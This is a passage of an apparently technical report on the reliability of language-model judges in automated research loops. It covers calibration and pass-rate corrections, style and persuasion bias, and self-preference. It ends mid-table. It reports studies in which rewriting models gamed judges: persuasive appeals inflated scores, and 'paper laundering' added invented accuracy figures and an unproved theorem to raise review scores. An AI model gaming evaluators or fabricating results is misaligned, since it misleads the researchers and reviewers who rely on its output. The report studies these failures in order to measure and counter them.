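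Allowing fractional scores recovers some of the same information. In one run with whole numbers, Gemma 3 27B gave 2,643 of the 2,780 articles a 3. When the prompt allowed fractions, the model used at least 14 different scores, and its rankings tended to improve.

These rankings are still far from precise. Gemma's correlation with the reference scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.279 across whole-number prompts that meant the same thing. If the scores followed a bell-shaped distribution, Gemma would put a random pair of articles in the right order about 59% of the time at a correlation of 0.279. Weaknesses in the reference scores probably lower the correlation. Thelwall assigned them himself, although he isn't an expert in these fields. Thelwall and Mohammadi also used departments' average REF scores, because the REF had deleted the scores of individual articles.

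A judge can also rank work incorrectly. *Research evaluation with ChatGPT* (2024) notes that earlier work found a negative correlation between ChatGPT's scores and departments' REF scores in clinical medicine. A group should therefore check even the ranking separately in each field.

Langfeldt and colleagues point out that a score of 3.05 is almost useless until it is converted to a percentile, such as the top 10% of the articles in a set. A percentile is enough for choosing which articles to read first but, like a tournament rating, it only ranks an article against the others in the set.

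### Checking stated confidence

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) describes two ways to get probabilities from a judge. One is to ask it for a percentage for each possible grade. The other is to read the probabilities the model assigns to each grade just before it writes one.

To check such probabilities, group the anchors by what the judge stated and count how many in each group are good. Suppose a judge does this for 200 ideas:

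| Average stated probability | Ideas | Share that are good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 60 | 30% | 20 points |
| 70% | 60 | 45% | 25 points |
| 90% | 40 | 60% | 30 points |

A reliability diagram plots the third column against the first. Perfect calibration would put every point on the diagonal, but here all four points lie below it, so the judge is overconfident. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the number of ideas in each group:

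0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 21.5 points

The error depends on how the analyst draws the groups, and small groups produce gaps by chance. With groups of this size, even a perfectly calibrated judge would typically show an error of about 5 points. A low error also doesn't show that a judge can tell good ideas from bad ones. In this example 38.5% of the ideas are good, so a judge that gave every idea a 38.5% chance of being good would have zero error but would not help anyone choose between them.

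A reliability diagram groups items by forecast. Bansal and colleagues instead grouped them by outcome when they found that models underestimated large changes. This finding alone doesn't show that the models were too cautious, because part of every outcome is unpredictable and good forecasts therefore vary less than outcomes do. If the average change is near zero, a well-calibrated forecaster with Claude Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would on average predict only about half of each change.

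### Rescaling the scores

Logistic rescaling fits an S-shaped curve to the anchors:

probability of being good = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Fitting sets a and b to match the labels as closely as possible. If a = −4.2 and b = 0.6, a score of 5 means a 23% chance that the idea is good, a 7 means 50% and a 9 means 77%. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it works with a fairly small anchor set, but the true relation between score and probability may not follow this curve.

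Isotonic rescaling assumes only that the probability that an item is good never falls as its score rises. Suppose 20% of the anchors scoring 5 are good, 40% of those scoring 6, 30% of those scoring 7 and 60% of those scoring 8. The drop between 6 and 7 violates this assumption, so the method merges those two groups and, if they are equally large, gives both a probability of 35%. It can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more anchors, because with few it will also fit chance variation.

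Neither method can separate items that have the same score. If a judge gives nearly everything a 3, the items need repeated scoring or fractional scores before calibration.

### Correcting a pass rate

Many loops use the judge as a gate that passes or rejects each idea. Suppose the judge passes 60% of 1,000 ideas. On the anchor set it passes 85% of the good ideas (its sensitivity) and rejects 60% of the bad ones (its specificity). The ideas that pass are a mixture of good ones and mistakes:

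pass rate = sensitivity × share good + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share good)

Solving for the share of good ideas gives

share good = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.60 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.45 = 44%

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 378 | 67 | 444 |
| Bad ideas | 222 | 333 | 556 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

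(Differences of one are due to rounding.) Of the 600 ideas that passed, 378 are good, or about 63%. The anchor labels define "good", so if experts supplied the labels, 44% is the share that experts would call good.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and epidemiologists have used it since. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges and show when the raw pass rate is too high or too low. In this example, it is too high whenever fewer than 73% of the ideas are good. A loop that produced only bad ideas would still have a pass rate of 40%.

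The 44% is uncertain because both the ideas and the anchors are samples. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, where p is the pass rate, g the corrected share, n the number of graded ideas, and m_good and m_bad the numbers of good and bad anchors:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_bad + g² × sens(1 − sens)/m_good] / (sens + spec − 1)²

With 100 good and 100 bad anchors, the three terms in the bracket are 0.00024, 0.00074 and 0.00025. Dividing their sum by 0.45² gives 0.0061, and the square root of that is the standard error, 7.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from 29% to 60%. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small adjustment that makes the interval more accurate for small samples, but it hardly changes this one. The 63% also has a wide interval, roughly 44% to 82%.

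Grading more ideas would barely narrow the interval. Even with an unlimited number, it would still run from 31% to 58%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the anchors. The denominator is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Here it is 0.45, so dividing by it more than doubles any error in the numerator.

The group might do better without a judge this weak. If experts labelled 200 ideas drawn at random from the batch and the group counted the good ones, the margin of error would be about 7 points instead of 15. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can give a better estimate than the same number of human labels alone only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes between chatbots was accurate enough to do so.

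A bootstrap can produce an interval without the formula. It resamples the data thousands of times, repeats the correction each time and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a bootstrap when GPT-5.4 sorted 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers into similar and not similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The bootstrap resampled whole papers instead of individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper are not independent. Ideas that descend from the same parent in a research loop are not independent either, so a bootstrap should resample them as a group.

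### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores with the human labels, and it works for scores as well as pass rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any machine-learning system whose predictions are cheap but imperfect. The estimate has two parts:

estimated human mean = judge's mean over all items + mean of (human − judge) on the anchors

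Suppose a judge gives 2,000 ideas an average score of 6.4. On another 100 ideas drawn at random from the same source, the judge's average is 6.3 and the experts' is 5.2. The judge scores 1.1 points too high, so the corrected average for the 2,000 ideas is 6.4 − 1.1 = 5.3. This correction works whatever the reason for the high scores, as long as the 100 ideas are a random sample.

The variance also has two parts, for N unlabelled ideas and n anchors:

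variance = (variance of the judge's scores)/N + (variance of human − judge)/n

Suppose the experts' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the correlation between them is 0.6. The variance of the difference is then 1.5² + 1.0² − 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 1.45, and the estimate's total variance is 1.0/2,000 + 1.45/100 = 0.015. The 95% interval is 5.3 ± 0.24. The experts' 100 scores alone would give 5.2 ± 0.29.

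The gain can also be negative. If the correlation were 0.3, the variance of the difference would rise to 2.35, more than the 2.25 of the experts' scores themselves, and the judge would make the estimate worse. A tuned version called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge less weight:

estimate = human mean on anchors + λ × (judge's mean over all items − judge's mean on anchors)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value here is 0.86 when the correlation is 0.6 and 0.43 when it is 0.3.

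The tuned version also uses the labels better in the pass-rate example. The table assumes that the 200 anchors are a random sample from the batch.

| Method | Margin of error on the share of good ideas |
|---|---|
| Pass-rate correction | 15 points |
| Human labels alone | 7 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 6 points |

### How many labels does a judge save?

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb for planning an anchor set. When there are many more unlabelled items than anchors, using a judge multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1 − R², where R is the judge's correlation with the labels. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number by about 36%, and 0.3 reduces it by about 9%. In the example above, estimating an average score to within 0.2 points would take about 216 labels without a judge, or roughly 140 with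 a judge whose correlation is 0.6.

Under this rule, a judge can save little when experts disagree. If two reviewers' scores correlate at 0.14, as in the sample of ICLR papers, a judge's agreement with one reviewer is capped at a level that limits the saving to 14%. Using the average of four reviewers' scores as the label raises the limit to 39%, but each label then requires four reviews.

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports gains of a similar size. On one set of tasks, earlier versions of the method produced intervals 91% to 93% as wide as those from human labels alone, and the paper's own version produced intervals 85% as wide. A reduction to 85% means that about 28% fewer human labels are needed for the same interval width.

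Chen and colleagues show that, for estimating an average, the most efficient rescaling replaces each judge score with the mean human label at that score. Isotonic rescaling estimates this curve of means if human labels rise with the judge's scores. Researchers should use different anchors for fitting the curve and for the correction, or rotate between subsets, because a curve looks more accurate than it is on the labels used to fit it. The same applies to anchors used to improve the judge's prompt.

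### The same candidate still wins

Suppose the judge gives idea A an 8.5 and idea B an 8.0, and that experts would prefer B. The logistic curve above turns these scores into probabilities of 71% and 65%. These may be much better calibrated, but A still ranks above B. Any rescaling that always rises with the score preserves the ranking, so a loop that selects the highest-scoring candidate will select the same one before and after calibration. Isotonic rescaling can create ties, but it can't put B ahead. Prediction-powered inference and the pass-rate correction estimate an average for the whole batch and leave individual scores unchanged.

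Rescaling does affect decisions that depend on the level of a score. A group that runs an experiment only if the idea has at least a 70% chance of being good would run A and not B. It could not apply this rule to the uncorrected scores. Calibration can also put scores from two judges with different scales on a common scale. A correction can change how a single judge's scores rank the ideas only if it uses information beyond the score, such as the length of the proposal.

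### Anchors for the top of the ranking

An automated research loop depends most on the few items with the highest scores, but an anchor set of ordinary items contains few of these. The judge's error rates may also be different for them. An idea can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so selecting the highest-scoring ideas also favors those the judge overrates.

The pass-rate example shows how much a change in error rates matters. Suppose that 44% of the ideas in later rounds of the loop are still good, but the bad ones have become more convincing and specificity has fallen from 0.60 to 0.50. The judge now passes 66% of the ideas. A group that still uses the old specificity would calculate that 57% of them are good and report a gain of 12 points, although the share of good ideas had not changed.

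Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a larger error in real data. Two judges marked two models' answers to biology exam questions. The models were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A pass-rate correction that used the same error rates for both models increased that deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

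Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate anchors for each model, put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. On mathematics questions, the shared correction showed a clear difference between the two models where there was almost none, even though the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them. The same mechanism applies in a research loop, because each round selects or trains for output that the judge scores more highly. The size of the errors may differ there, since these were exam answers from two different generators.

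Lee and colleagues show that the pass-rate correction still works when a new batch has a different proportion of good ideas from the anchor set, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference generally becomes biased in that case, so it needs anchors from the current batch. Neither method is reliable with old anchors if the judge has become easier to fool.

An anchor set for a loop should include a random sample of all its output and an extra sample of its top-scoring items. About 100 anchors from the top tenth would estimate the share of good ideas there to within 10 percentage points, and getting within 5 would take nearly 400. Estimates for the whole batch must weight each group by its share of the batch, not by its number of anchors. If experts call 50% of the top tenth good and 40% of the rest, the overall share is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 40 = 41%. *Stratified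 Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found that separate corrections for different groups of items can produce considerably narrower confidence intervals than a single correction.

People should choose the anchors by a fixed random rule, not by which items look interesting at the time. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most of these methods assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results, although newer versions relax this assumption.

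The labels also have to come from people or experiments. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 reference items for code quality. A model calibrated on those 15 labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement the paper measured was between one model and another.

When a group replaces its judge, it can run the new judge on the existing anchors and recalculate the correction without any new labels. Even a minor upgrade requires this, since *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes. When the group replaces the generator, experts have to label a fresh sample, because the new output may mislead the judge in new ways. A loop that keeps learning from the judge's scores is in effect a new generator every few rounds, so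 it needs new labels for as long as it runs.

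## How far does wording change a score when the content is fixed?

Calibration needs trusted labels, but a group can measure one of a judge's faults without any. It takes a piece of work, rewrites it without changing what the work claims or shows, and gives both versions to the judge. In the sum from the first section, score = substance + weight × presentation + noise, the substance then cancels:

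score of B − score of A = weight × (presentation of B − presentation of A) + difference in noise

If rewording a text without changing its content consistently raises its score, the rise is score inflation. The reverse test keeps the style as similar as possible and makes the substance worse, for example by adding a logical error, and the score should then fall. A judge has to pass both tests, because one that gave every text a 6 would pass the first and fail the second.

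A judge that sometimes changes its choice at random can look biased by wording. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) account for this by also sending the original text twice. Suppose a judge changes its choice on 26 of 100 pairs after a rewording, and on 10 of 100 when it sees the same pair again. The difference, 16 in 100, is a cautious estimate of the wording's effect, which can be slightly too low because chance sometimes reverses a change that the wording caused.

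### Persuasion added to wrong answers

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether persuasive language changes scores in mathematics, where it should make no difference. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. People checked that each solution had a traceable line of reasoning. Judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without one of seven kinds of persuasive appeal. For four of the 14 judges, the table gives the average percentage change in score across the six benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

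| Appeal | What the added text suggests | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge approved similar work before | +4.9 | +2.4 | +4.0 | +1.7 |
| Reciprocity | The author's effort deserves a fair return | +2.6 | +2.1 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| Identity | The solution fits the judge's own values | +4.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Authority | An expert has approved the solution | +4.6 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −1.0 |
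| Flattery | The judge is perceptive | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 | −1.1 |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | +0.6 | +1.4 | −0.4 | −4.5 |
| Pity | The author worked in difficult conditions | −1.2 | +0.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |

The largest single rise was 8%, or about 0.3 points out of 5, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the consistency appeal on a benchmark with only 40 questions. Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable, but they count any rise as a successful attack and leave out the cases where the score fell when they average the size of the effect. GPT-4o's score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, so an appeal picked at random would usually have lowered it, though an author who could try them all would have found two that worked.

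Combining appeals to consistency and identity raised Qwen 2.5 14B's scores by an average of 7.8%, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Larger models were not reliably more resistant to appeals. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave higher scores after an appeal more often than the 8-billion version did.

Hwang and colleagues also tested pairwise judging on 100 questions, with Qwen 2.5 14B as the only judge. Without any appeal, solution A won 36% of comparisons, B won 41% and the rest were ties. Six of the seven kinds of appeal raised A's share of wins when added to A. The appeal to consistency raised it to 42%, but B still won 40.5%, so nearly all of A's gain came from comparisons that had been ties. The appeals seem to have worked mainly where the judge otherwise rated the solutions about equal, although 100 questions are too few to be sure.

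Telling the same judge to ignore persuasion and grade only the solution helped a little. It reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity, but not of appeals to identity or reciprocity. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect of persuasion, because the persuasive text often became part of its reasoning.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) describes tests on judges that read images as well as text. With the image, question and answer fixed, an ordinary plausible explanation shifted verdicts about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. This matters for automated research because the output of idea generators routinely includes explanations of why the ideas should work.

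### What newer judges respond to

The newest judge in the persuasion experiments, GPT-4.1 mini, dates from April 2025. Lukassen and colleagues tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They counted an effect as a bias only if it changed clearly more than 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, none of the 2026 judges was biased by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a label saying a famous model wrote it. The order of the answers also had almost no remaining effect on their verdicts.

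Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation still changed verdicts, at least as much as in 2024. On questions with definite answers, the 2026 judges picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time before any rewriting. They averaged 77% to 84% across the tests of emotional tone and padding.

Some of that fall may be justified. In each of these pairs, both answers were correct, and one was better only because it was clearer. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made the clearer answer harder to follow. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, which is consistent with this explanation. The judges mostly marked down answers with invented citations, and a reader who noticed that a citation was invented might do the same. Lukassen and colleagues say that only human ratings of the same rewrites could settle the question for emotional tone.

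Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are mostly language models adapted to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. The typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation, and fell to 41% when the better answer had it. A test should therefore add the same cue to each answer in turn, because adding it only to the worse one would make a reaction to the citation look like good judgement.

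The same models did well on a version of the reverse test, in which breaking the reasoning in the better answer cut the typical model's probability for that answer by 83 percentage points. A judge can therefore be sensitive to both substance and presentation. Several cues also moved the probability by more than 10 points on about a fifth of the prompts without changing the choice. These shifts are harmless if a loop uses only the choice, but they affect training if the probability is the reward.

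### Fifteen versions of a research idea

These experiments used answers to questions. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to research ideas. Their benchmark, SciStyleBench, starts from 600 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the variants of each idea, which fall into four groups:

- **Reference versions:** the original text, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric.
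- **Style only:** wordier, more visionary, more confident, more insistent on novelty, or more focused on applications.
- **Substance:** a hollow version that keeps the persuasive language but loses its support, a version with a logical flaw, and an enriched version with more substance.
- **Mixtures:** for example, a flawed idea stated with great confidence, or a hollow one with a grand vision and claims of novelty.

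The judges scored all 15 versions for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity. They did this once with no background literature, once with papers from the idea's field, and once with 50 papers retrieved for that idea.

An invented example with a single score per version shows how the three measures work.

| Version | Substance | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | 6.0 |
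| Plain | Same | 6.0 |
| Visionary | Same | 6.6 |
| Flawed | Worse | 5.5 |
| Flawed and confident | Worse | 6.2 |

The Style Bias Index is the average size of the gap between the scores of a restyled version and the paraphrase, which is 0.6 here. The published formula also includes the plain version's score, but it cancels out. The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better substance scores higher. The judge succeeds here because the plain version outscores the flawed one. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share of pairs in which a good idea in plain language scores higher than a poor one in persuasive language. The judge fails here because the good idea scores 6.0 and the poor one 6.2.

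Four general-purpose judges had an average style bias of 0.566, a substance recognition of 0.504 and an adversarial win rate of 0.554. The last two measures count ties as failures, so values near 0.5 don't necessarily mean that the judges chose at random. Llama 3.1 8B, which recognised better substance only 14% of the time, probably gave many versions the same score. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had a style bias of only 0.078 when it was given papers from the field, but its substance recognition was zero, so it apparently no longer distinguished between the ideas.

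The style bias figure also includes noise. It averages the size of each gap regardless of direction, so random errors add to it instead of cancelling out. A judge with no style preference would still show a style bias of 0.56 if each of its scores had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Ji and colleagues do not correct for this by subtracting the gap between two scores for the same text, which Lukassen and colleagues in effect do.

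### Warning the judge about style

Ji and colleagues then added a module called SciStyleExtractor, in which a small trained model classifies a text's style, estimates how far it departs from neutral writing and adds an instruction, such as not to reward elaborate wording. The judge receives this note along with the original text, which the module neither rewrites nor reduces to its substance.

The table shows each measure before and after adding the module, averaged over the three background settings. The figures for individual judges are calculated from the published results.

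| Judge | Style bias (lower is better) | Substance recognition | Adversarial win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

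The study's most encouraging result is that all four judges became better at recognising substance. The evidence on style is much weaker. Average style bias fell, but only because it fell in the two smallest judges, and it rose in the other two. The module may have led those two to mark down ornate writing too heavily, which the index counts as bias just as it counts rewarding it.

A simpler prompt that told the judges to consider the influence of style before scoring was less effective. It left style bias at 0.581 and raised substance recognition only to 0.551. When a strong language model wrote the notes in place of the trained module, the adversarial win rate reached 0.853, but style bias rose to 0.999. Supplying retrieved papers reduced style bias but hardly helped the judges recognise substance.

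Rankings also remained unstable. An idea's rank moved by an average of 2.1 places between versions with direct judging and 2.8 with the module. Some of this movement is desirable, since a flawed version should drop, but purely stylistic changes still moved ideas. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared the top of each list with the ranking of the plain versions. About 5% of the top five changed, and about 16% of the top 30, or roughly five ideas. Each ranking contained only one style, but proposals in a real loop vary in polish, so style could affect the selection more.

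Two people checked a sample of the rewrites and found that the scientific substance was preserved in 92.5% of the style-only versions and 87.5% of the versions that combined vision, novelty and applications. Some of the changes in score may therefore have been justified. None of the judge models was a leading model of 2026, so the results may not apply to stronger ones.

### Do judges still prefer longer text?

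Early studies found that language-model judges favoured longer answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from April 2026, on a widely used set of chatbot answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, the study used a single pairwise rubric, and the answers differed in content as well as length. A judge that rewarded completeness and penalised filler could therefore show no overall correlation.

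*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In some pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other. In others, one answer had its ending cut, so the longer answer was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Overall, most of them tended to prefer longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

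Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 marked them down, often by enough to reject the better answer once it had been padded. A generator that adds filler is therefore likely to lose marks with a current judge. Removing useful detail to look concise might work better, but these tests did not measure whether it does.

### Do judges prefer their own work?

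Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. It is easy to overestimate, since a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. A model that got a hard question wrong may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and will then sometimes choose its own by chance, which can look like self-preference.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for both. The study measures how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer was worse than a competitor's, then replaces it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measures again. The difference between the two rates is the self-preference. On one set of open-ended questions, Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own worse answer 22% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than for the replacement. Across reproductions of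 four earlier studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. Some self-preference remained, particularly in certain models.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then judged their own and one another's choices on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 scored its own choices 1.09 points higher than the other models' choices, but most of the other judges also rated them highly. After adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06), excluding two judges that gave nearly everything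 the same scores.

Judges scored a set of choices about 0.4 points higher when the prompt described the choices as the judge's own than when it attributed them to another model, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this pattern. A loop should therefore hide the author's identity from its judge. That may not be enough for ordinary prose, because a judge might still favour a familiar style. This experiment deliberately removed that cue. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found judges favour their own model family even after adjusting for quality.

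*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, describes a check that works for prose. The check compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the average rank outside judges give the same answer. Because the text is identical, its quality cancels out of the comparison. A research group could run this check on its generator's proposals, as long as the outside judges come from other model families.

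### Why judges may reward polish

Human reviewers used to have some reason to treat polished writing as a sign of good work, since teams that wrote carefully had often done careful research too. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined whether this still holds, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detector to estimate from each abstract whether the authors had used a language model. They measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word, and took publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

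More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among preprints without signs of model use, but with a lower chance among model-assisted preprints. This reversal appeared in all three archives studied. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for a separate set of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and with promotional language in place of complexity as the measure of writing.

A language-model judge learns from a lot of text written before this change, so it may have learned to associate polished writing with merit. That would explain some of the results in this section, but none of these studies tested it. The preprint study doesn't show that using a model makes research worse, because authors with weaker results may rely on models more, and the detector probably misses people who edit the model's text heavily. Its data also end before the current generation of models.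 Long words and sentences are a poor measure of clarity, so the reversal is evidence against rewarding text that sounds sophisticated, but we can't infer much from it about text that is easy to follow.

### When presentation should count

Clarity is part of a finished paper's quality, and a judge should reward it, since unclear writing slows every reader down and hides mistakes. Clarity should count for less when a loop is choosing which experiment to run, because rewriting a proposal takes much less time and compute than running the wrong experiment.

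As a practical rule, if an editor who knew only the original text could have made the change, the new version contains no new evidence, and its scores for novelty, feasibility and rigour should stay the same. If the new version names a control experiment that the original left out, its substance has improved and a higher score is fair. The main exception is an original so unclear that the judge couldn't tell what the author was proposing. A clearer version can then justify changing every score, because the judge is seeing the substance for the first time.

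Keeping a separate score for clarity makes the rule easier to apply. In SciStyleBench, clarity scores changed the most, by an average of 1.185 points, and much of that change may be legitimate. Leaving clarity out would reduce the judges' average style bias from 0.566 to about 0.41. The 0.702-point change in feasibility scores is much harder to defend, because a more confident or visionary description doesn't make an experiment easier to carry out.

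## Can rewriting a paper raise its score without new results?

Most of the tests so far changed a short text, such as an answer or a research idea, but a finished paper contains much more that a model can rewrite. Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for automatic rewriting that raises a paper's score from a language-model judge without improving the science.

### One rewrite for 25 cents

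They drew 60 papers at random from the ICLR 2026 submissions. A judge read each paper as a PDF and wrote a review with a score from 1 to 10. A second model, the launderer, then received the paper's source text, the review and the score, with instructions to address every criticism and aim for a 10. It had to keep all the figures and tables and stay within about 5% of the original length. It had one attempt, and nobody checked its work before the judge scored the new version. Each rewrite cost about $0.25.

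The team tested all 24 combinations of four sets of instructions, two launderers (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three judges (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5). One set of instructions also asked the launderer to sway an automated reviewer through subtle framing. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across the combinations, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly all of them.

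GPT-5.4's rewrites raised scores more than the other model's did with every judge. The GPT judges tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues interpret as self-preference. But both models that rewrote the papers were GPT models, so Claude may respond less to rewriting of any kind.

### What the launderer changed

On average, a rewrite added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed 29. It added 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. The largest stylistic change was therefore towards more caution, and some of it may have been an improvement. The instructions were to make claims of an appropriate scope, and the judges were told in their guidelines to reward authors who are open about limitations.

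Rewriting also made the papers more alike. The average similarity between pairs of papers, measured on their abstracts and introductions, rose from 0.497 to 0.529, where 1 is the closest possible match in meaning. The size of this effect is hard to interpret because the published analysis covers 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers can form only 1,770.

Baumann and colleagues read five of the rewrites that had gained at least one point. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer accounts of the contributions, but some went further. One paper now had an ablation study with invented accuracy figures, another had a new theorem with no proof in the original, and a third had a section of generic answers to the reviewer's questions.

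The instructions help explain these additions. The launderer had to supply comparisons and methodological details that the reviewer had found missing, but it couldn't run experiments, so it could only supply new results by inventing them. The gain of 0.45 points therefore reflects both better presentation and credit for false content. The five papers were chosen for their large gains, so they can't show how common the inventions were among all 60. Judges don't always lower a score when they notice a problem. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model reviewers gave fabricated papers acceptance-level scores even where they voiced concerns about integrity.

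Clarity and citations were among the judges' official criteria, so honest editing would have earned part of the score gain. The experiment recorded only one overall score per review, so it can't show how large that part was. Baumann and colleagues accept that models can help authors write better, but point out that laundering involves no new experiments and no human check, even though conferences hold authors responsible for everything they submit.

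### High scores and shared preferences

Even before any rewriting, the judges scored papers higher than human reviewers did. The GPT judge averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, while the humans averaged 4.3, on a scale where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it. The 3-point gap between the GPT judge and the humans is nearly seven times the gain from laundering. Calibration can remove a gap that applies to every paper, but it can't easily remove the laundering gain, because only rewritten papers receive it.

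The judges' scores had a correlation of only 0.15 with those of individual human reviewers, but human reviewers of the same papers agreed no better with each other. The correlation of 0.49 between the GPT judge and Claude is more revealing. Separately, the GPT judge had a correlation of 0.26 with human reviewers and Claude 0.12. If the two judges had nothing in common beyond what each shares with the humans, their correlation would be about

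0.26 × 0.12 / 0.14 = 0.22

where 0.14 is the correlation between two humans. All of these figures come from 60 papers and are rough, but they suggest that the judges share preferences that human reviewers don't. Baumann and colleagues argue that this makes gaming easier. A trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next, whereas a rewrite that pleases one model will often please another.

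### Ten rounds of small edits

Hatzel and colleagues tested rewriting on a much larger set, 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, about a third of them rejected. In each round, a judge (Qwen3.6-35B) reviewed the paper, and an editing model then chose one criticism and made one kind of edit in response. After ten rounds, the team compared the judge's latest score with its first.

They ran this loop with three sets of instructions. The "constrained" version allowed only cosmetic edits, and the "default" version was meant neither to forbid nor to encourage deeper changes. The "adversarial" version let the model invent evidence and improve the reported results. As a control, the judge scored the unedited papers ten more times.

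| Setting | Score rose | No change | Score fell | Rises minus falls |
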